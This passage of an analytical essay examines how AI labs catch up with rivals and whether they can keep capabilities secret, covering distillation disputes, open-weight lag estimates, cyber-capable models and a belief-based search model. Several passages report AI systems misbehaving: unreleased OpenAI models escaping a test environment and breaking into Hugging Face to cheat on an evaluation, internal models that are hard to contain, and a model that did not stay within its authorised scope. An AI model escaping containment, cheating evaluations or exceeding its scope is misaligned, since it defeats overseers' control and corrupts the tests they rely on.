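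The two sides may also be talking about different things. Outsiders could not have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI hid it, but they could have collected final answers from o1 or from older models such as GPT-4o. Such answers could improve a base model or teach it a helpful style, and a better base model learns more from reinforcement learning. If OpenAI's allegation is true, DeepSeek deserves less credit for the quality of its models, but the allegation would not show that DeepSeek copied the way R1 learned to reason. Without the evidence, outsiders can't say how much any copying helped.

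On 27 December 2024, a month before the dispute became public, Altman wrote on X that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works, and extremely hard to do something new and risky when you don't know whether it will work. He named nobody, but DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V3 the day before, and many readers assumed he meant DeepSeek. The remark is close to Wiener's point about problems with known answers, though Altman had an interest in making rivals' work look easy.

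The record partly supports his remark. OpenAI had been working on reasoning for at least ten months before o1, if Reuters was right about the project in November 2023, and rivals released their versions within ten to 24 weeks of o1. But they had also started before o1 appeared, so their work took longer than those intervals suggest. After GPT-3, rivals still took between half a year and two years to produce their own versions, although they knew that it worked and had read how. So knowing that a result is possible speeds up copying only if the rival wants the result and has the means to reproduce it.

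OpenAI had already improved on the result that DeepSeek matched. It announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

### Two cyber models in one month

In 2026 two American laboratories reached a similar level of skill at cyberattacks at almost the same time. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April it reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in some runs, which no earlier model had done. By early May it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could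 also complete it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Developing a model takes longer than that, even when it keeps its predecessor's base. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 about two months later, in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that it had kept the same base model and only done more of the later training. OpenAI therefore can't have built GPT-5.5's cyber skills in response to Mythos Preview, although the announcement may have influenced when OpenAI released the model and how it described GPT-5.5.

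The two companies were also level before April. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. On the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, they score 155.3 and 155.9, a difference well within the margin of error. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, also groups them as the most capable models of their time on its cyber tasks. The most likely explanation for April is that both companies kept improving at about the same rate. Neither needed to see the other's model first, and OpenAI could not have trained on the outputs of a model that Anthropic had barely released.

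### How far behind are the followers?

OpenAI and Anthropic work on similar problems with similar resources, so laboratories with less money are a better test of catching up. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the leading American models are closed. Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's newer results, up to late October 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses another composite index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and finds when a closed model first reached an open model's score. AISI tests models on short cyber tasks and on its simulated networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive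 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research of 291 cyberattack tasks.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | general capability, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | 3.4 months |
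| AISI | cyber, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | cyber, models released in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder | cyberattack tasks, 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimates of the lag depend on lenient definitions of catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of four months counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of resampled estimates. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points, which it says is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so four months probably understates the lag.

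Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune models to them. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers who run open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which would make the gap look larger. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objects that these comparisons often give a model only a simple set-up for coding, without the software that its developer trained it to use. Using Epoch AI's index, it puts the gap since R1 at roughly three to seven months.

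A single model's lag also varies by task. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI has also tested fewer networks than short tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

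All four causes of catching up probably contribute to these lags. Every release of a closed model shows followers what is possible. DeepSeek and others publish methods that their competitors can use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs for training. The followers also do their own research, as DeepSeek did when it developed its algorithm before o1.

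Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a tenth of its rough estimate for GPT-5. This doesn't show that they are copies. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, took a similar amount, 4.9 × 10²⁴, and scored lower than both. Methods have improved for everyone, so a new model can nearly match an older one that took far more computing without being a copy. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is imperfect, though, because OpenAI could have distilled it from its own larger models.

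The steady lag doesn't measure how much a demonstration contributes. A five-month lag could arise because followers start only when a leader releases a model and then need five months to reproduce it. It could also arise if they pay no attention to the leader and follow the same path with less computing. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when each project began, which laboratories seldom disclose.

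Mythos Preview was a sudden jump, and it is still unclear whether open-weight models will match it. In July AISI warned that the open models' progress up to then did not predict whether they would match the jumps of April. In mid-October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August. It scored where closed models had stood six or seven months before its release, in January or February. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview then, so more than six months after the announcement, the best open-weight model still seemed to be at a level from before Mythos Preview. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's cyber skills as "emergent", meaning that they came with better coding and general training. If that is right, the company improved at cyberattacks without first having to decide that Mythos Preview was worth copying.

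A model that lags on an index can still be useful to an attacker. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users in an update. Each fix showed where a flaw was, so the model did not have to discover it.

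## Could an AI developer keep a capability secret because rivals did not believe in it?

In 2026 the public could not use the strongest AI models, but outsiders kept learning about them. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. Rival laboratories have little reason to dismiss such reports, so their disbelief probably could not hide a general advance. Disbelief might hide a particular method they had rejected, or a capability that its owner used without leaving traces. It might also keep officials and the public in the company's own country from noticing what it had built.

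### Who would have to disbelieve?

A rival laboratory that believed reports of the capability could try to build it too. A rival state could do the same, steal the model, or sabotage the project. Officials at home could restrict the capability or stop the work. These groups know different things and have different reasons to doubt the reports.

Rival laboratories already expect large advances. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, by the Financial Times' count, much of it in computing for AI. Companies that spend on this scale are already looking for large advances, whether or not they believe a competitor's claims.

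Many experts are more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined strictly as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, expected it in 2047.

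These forecasts are slow, but they are not disbelief in the search model's sense. The experts' p is about 0.8 and their r is low, which means they think the feat is probably possible, but not yet. Even odds by 2050 amount to about 3 per cent a year if the chance is the same every year. If a company built AGI in 2027, many of these experts would reasonably doubt the first reports. That would protect the company only if its competitors shared the doubt, and the competitors are betting on an earlier date. The protection depends most on the least sceptical rival. If ten laboratories could copy a feat, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of dismissing it, the chance that all ten would dismiss it is only about 11 per cent. Opinions in a field tend to move together, so a shared mistake is likelier than that.

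There is less evidence about rival states. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese leadership "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning not yet convinced that AGI was close. Since then Chinese laboratories have followed American ones within months, and the Chinese press has reported on unreleased American models. On 30 August 2026 Sina's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成！参数高达10万亿* (2026) carried an unconfirmed story that OpenAI had finished the first stage of training a model called Bel, with up to 10 trillion parameters. This shows that people in China are paying attention, but not what the leaders in Beijing believe. Historians learned what Stalin believed about the atomic bomb mainly from archives and memoirs.

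Opinion in the United States is divided. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that after Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, thought the laboratories would have to shut if their models proved unsafe, but regarded the present fears as a distraction.

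### Why outsiders might dismiss a true report

AI companies profit when people think their products are powerful, so outsiders discount what they say, and even a warning can sound like a boast. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, its prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors, which a reader could take as candour, legal caution or advertising.

Hype hides a secret capability better from officials than from competitors, who can compare claims about it with their own results. Suppose an employee says that a company's secret model can replace its research staff. Such claims are common, so assume that outsiders would hear one with 80 per cent probability if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. By Bayes' rule, an official who had given the claim a 3 per cent chance would raise this to about 20 per cent, and could reasonably wait for more evidence.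 A rival laboratory whose own models were improving quickly might start at 30 per cent and end at 77.

A company could exploit this by spreading false leaks, so that a real one would look like another fake. There is no public evidence that any company has done so. A whistleblower would need evidence harder to dismiss than a social media post, such as records of the model in use or a large body of internal correspondence.

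Some capabilities produce results that outsiders can check. When OpenAI published a mathematical result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so sceptics could verify the result without trusting OpenAI. A company's claim that a model has sped up its research can't be checked this way.

### Could a company keep the work inside?

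Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects companies to try to keep capabilities secret. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 post, he guessed that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would extend this delay while they used the system to build better ones, because they would fear a public backlash, a shutdown and competitors racing harder. He thought they would probably tell the White House, because a president who already knew would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

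The usual objection that such a project would need too many people to stay quiet assumes human staff. Suppose that AI systems start to improve AI research so fast that they soon surpass people, a process often called an intelligence explosion. A few senior researchers could then direct thousands of AI workers. A company can read everything these workers write and erase their memories, and they cannot take a job elsewhere. It could use the same systems to watch its remaining employees. It could fund the work by selling weaker models, or by supplying a few firms in fields such as finance, where clever analysis is very profitable. The buildings would reveal little, because a data centre that serves the public looks much like one that runs secret research.

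A secret intelligence explosion still seems unlikely. A company may need customers to use a model in order to improve it, investors want to see products, and foreign intelligence agencies would be looking for signs of an intelligence explosion. The AI models that would do the work have also been poor at keeping secrets, because attacking other companies' computers draws attention to their developer. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Mills's sources say that the newest internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in tests.

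The companies are nevertheless debating whether to reserve their best models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which customers could use such a model only through finished products for business, science or mathematics. Rivals would then see what the model could do but would find it harder to collect the raw outputs needed for distillation. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

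### A method that others have written off

Rivals can expect powerful AI and still be wrong about how to build it. In 2020 several laboratories wanted general AI but doubted that scale alone would get them there. Their doubt gave OpenAI part of its lead with GPT-3. Similarly, in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

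The search model shows how long such a mistake could last. Suppose a rival gives a capability a 0.9 chance of being possible. It divides 0.88 of this evenly among nine popular routes and assigns the other 0.02 to a tenth, which is the one that works. As before, the prize is 100, a year's work on one route costs 2, and a year on the right route succeeds with probability 0.3. The rival tries the popular routes first, and each failure slightly raises its estimate that the tenth will work. It turns to the tenth only after five failures on each of the others. That takes 45 years if it tries one route at a time, and five years if it can pay for nine at once.

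Now suppose somebody demonstrates the capability without showing how it works. The rival's belief rises from 0.9 to 1, but the tenth route still looks the least likely, so the rival still tries each of the others five times first and saves no time. If the demonstration also reveals the route, the rival goes straight to it and succeeds in 3.3 years on average.

A demonstration hardly changes the rival's motive either. For a rival with only one route and a belief of 0.9, a year's search is worth 27 before the demonstration and 30 after it. Without the demonstration, it would give up after 14 failures, but it would miss a feasible feat less than 1 per cent of the time. If effort rises in proportion to belief, as in Hussain's race, the demonstration makes this rival work 11 per cent harder, while the sceptic who started at 0.05 would work 20 times as hard. AI laboratories today look much more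 like the rival at 0.9, so a developer has more reason to hide the direction of its work than to hide its success.

Szilard understood the value of hiding a research direction. Aschenbrenner recalls that he urged American physicists to withhold their results on fission, and that most of them refused at first. By 1940 they had accepted some secrecy, and they did not publish Enrico Fermi's finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists working on fission turned from graphite to heavy water, which they struggled to get enough of.

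Disbelief protects a secret less well when rivals have a lot of money. The largest AI laboratories can fund many approaches at once, including a few that most of their own staff consider hopeless. They also watch each other for signs of a change of direction. Flerov noticed when American physicists stopped publishing on fission, but the leading AI laboratories have all stopped publishing their main advances, so a rival can now learn little from silence on any one subject.

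### Capabilities that leave few traces

A developer could also use a capability without showing it to anyone, as the Allies did with Ultra. The closest case so far involves software flaws. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit such flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as serious. The model had also helped write working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

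An attacker who knows of an unreported software flaw is in much the same position as a code-breaker, because the advantage lasts until the victim learns of the flaw and fixes it. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux flaws, with proposed fixes, to Linux's maintainers. If it had kept the flaws secret and exploited them sparingly, each victim could have blamed a stolen password or a careless employee.

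An intelligence agency with the same list of flaws might have kept quiet, but AI models' ability to find such flaws is no longer secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised it, so software makers have a reason to run similar models on their own code. An attacker can rely only on the software maker not having found a particular flaw yet, and others with similar models may find and report it.

A mathematical attack on a common cipher would be harder to detect. The cipher that Cocks and the MIT group invented is safe only while nobody can quickly find the two primes behind a large number. People trust it largely because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades and failed, but those failures are evidence only about the approaches they tried. A laboratory whose model found a fast method could read messages for years without leaving a trace on the victims' computers. There is no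 evidence that any model has done this. Many organisations are already replacing such ciphers because they fear quantum computers will break them, and this could end the laboratory's advantage by accident.

### The rumour that reached OpenAI

The best-documented leak between AI laboratories began with a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer to whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the breakdown, running on a model that the public could not use. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of this model as "significantly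 more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its strongest released model.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) compares OpenAI's account with that of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude and on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September, 17 days later, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They say the rumour and a jump in their new model's performance led them to set the model to work on all the institute's open problems. It reached a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after they launched the first agents.

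The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had results on three related equations, but OpenAI's researchers later concluded that the pair had not solved the prize problem. The rumour still helped to start a successful search, as Ōyagi's mistaken report did for the oxygen torpedo.

The two sides disagree about what else the rumour contained. Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem. He alleges that after hearing of his work, the team concentrated on "forcing", a neglected version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that his team had used the pair's prompts or proofs, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days*. OpenAI later said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models,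 but that it could not rule this out. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI learned from the leak where to look, and that probably mattered more than the encouragement, because the company already had a strong new model and good reason to try it on hard problems.

The search also took four days instead of years, though OpenAI said the computing had cost millions of dollars, roughly 1,000 times what it had spent on earlier mathematical results. Disbelief protects a secret less when AI agents make searching cheaper. In the search model, cutting the cost of a year's search to a tenth also cuts the belief a rival needs to justify searching to a tenth, from 6.7 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The effect should be strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker where testing requires a laboratory or a factory.

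### Why AI secrets come out

Word of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress reached OpenAI within 17 days, although only a few people can have known the details. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that thousands of people at the leading laboratories could see the most important secrets and talked about them at parties in San Francisco. A rival could offer one of them $100 million to change jobs. Mills found more than two dozen people willing to discuss unreleased models, even though the companies had strong commercial reasons for secrecy.

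AI companies also want to publicize their results. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result three days after the agents reached it. It spent millions of dollars on the problem and says it won't claim the $1 million prize, so it probably wanted to build its reputation among customers, recruits and investors. Companies also fear losing the credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results a few hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Willison describes the publication as hasty.

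Unreleased models had produced public results before. According to Smithsonian magazine, an internal OpenAI model had earlier in 2026 solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Alpöge had used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. By late November Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question more than 150 years old, developed with help from a research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the proof.

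Safety problems also expose unreleased models. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders thus learned that the model existed, roughly when it was due and what was wrong with it. OpenAI confirmed in a document of 18 November that it had postponed the model because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. By then it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use.

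In these cases the public learned that a capability existed, but much of the method stayed secret. OpenAI said that it had begun training its mathematical model only in late August, so the announcement came within weeks, far sooner than Kokotajlo's three to nine months. The list includes only systems that became known, so it would miss any model that a company and its staff kept secret.

Large computing sites are harder to hide than models. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites could easily observe a possible government project in the American desert. Building underground could take three to five times as long, and cooling the machines would be difficult. Rivals can tell from a satellite picture how much computing a company has, but they can learn little from it about what its models can do.

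### What developers have to disclose

Some governments now require developers to reveal part of what they do internally. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, the largest developers must send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so officials may learn of a danger that rivals do not hear about. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most advanced models, would take effect on 1 January 2027.

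Companies have also promised more oversight. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month six technology companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a promise by the companies to "self-police".

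Outside evaluators could change what officials believe, even if they publish little, because they have less reason to exaggerate than company insiders. Suppose an evaluator would wrongly report the staff-replacing model 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an insider. The official who first put the chance that the model existed at 3 per cent would raise it to about 71 per cent after one report from the evaluator, compared with 20 per cent after one from the insider.

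Kokotajlo proposes going much further. He thinks a company should publish its internal models' scores once they pass certain tests, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally. It should also publish its argument that the work is safe and let employees criticise it in public. A company that did all this could not keep an important capability secret for long.

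### Do announcements still make rivals go faster?

Kokotajlo once thought openness about AGI would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thinks secrecy would mainly keep out the people who could check whether the systems were safe.

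A critic of the post replied that American companies don't spy on one another as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The critic argued that if a company published its internal results and let its employees talk, it would show other companies which research was working and help them raise money. Access for outside researchers would also make distillation easier. The critic thought the disagreement might depend on how much this would speed up other companies. A defender of the post answered that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on already, while the wider public can dismiss it as hype.

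The search model supports Kokotajlo on a rival laboratory's motive and his critic on its direction. A laboratory that already gives something a 0.9 probability of working gains little from hearing that it works, but much from hearing how. However, the laboratory's investors may put the probability at 0.3, and a competitor's success could persuade them to invest much more.

Gwern takes announcements much more seriously. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* he asks people who want the United States to reach AGI first what they would do next. He grants that America could win by a year or two, since "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing". But once it showed the system off, China and others would start racing "now that they know it's doable". They would have a growing idea of how to do it, and could copy or steal the first system. The winner would have perhaps a year to use its lead,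 and Gwern doubts that anyone has a plan for that year that a government would carry out.

Gwern and Kokotajlo therefore disagree about what the Chinese government is already doing. Kokotajlo's comparison supports Gwern. Soviet spies had described the American bomb in detail before Hiroshima, but Stalin greatly expanded his project only afterwards, when he had seen how valuable the weapon was. A Chinese government that had read every secret American report might likewise hold back until it saw what AGI could do. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union was at war for most of the time that its spies were reporting, and China is at peace.

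Aschenbrenner cares less about hiding that AGI is possible than about hiding how to build it. He thought the leaders' unpublished methods could help as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Many people may know the basic idea, but he estimated that only dozens at each laboratory need the important details of a given breakthrough, and a company can vet and watch that many. His example is trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. Disbelief doesn't protect these firms, because everyone knows they make money.

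Rivals' disbelief plays a part in Aschenbrenner's case for hope about China. American security, he wrote, has only to stay ahead of the effort that China puts into espionage, and that effort would stay moderate until Beijing was convinced that AGI was near and would decide the balance of power. In the search model, espionage is a kind of search, and it stays easy to resist while Beijing's estimate of p or V is low. This protection is fragile, because Aschenbrenner published his essays to persuade Americans of this, and Chinese officials could read them too. He expected that once Beijing was convinced, only a project with government help could keep a finished model from being stolen.

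### Deterrence that depends on belief

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes that rivals should know about each other's AI projects. The three expect that if a state saw a competitor about to gain complete dominance through AI, it would sabotage the project by corrupting its training, attacking its power supply or, at worst, bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage its project.

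The scheme fails if a rival doesn't believe the project is dangerous, because the rival would then have no reason to attack, and the developer, knowing this, would have no reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, since at most firms a spy would need only an unknown flaw in an employee's phone or the company's messaging software. But a rival can have the information and still doubt it, as Beria did when he suspected the reports from his British spies were a trap.

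A rival could also overestimate the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours alone can make states fear that a competitor is about to take a dangerous risk, and an attack on a harmless data centre could start a war. A state doesn't need to be sure before it attacks. If it expected to lose 1,000 units from a rival's dominance and 20 from sabotage, including retaliation, it would attack once it thought that dominance more than 2 per cent likely. With a threshold that low, a developer could not count on a rival's scepticism to keep its project safe.

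Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree on inspections. They suggest that AI programs could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model, so that inspectors would learn no trade secrets. They call this idea speculative. Until something like it exists, rivals can estimate how many chips a data centre holds, but must guess whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model.
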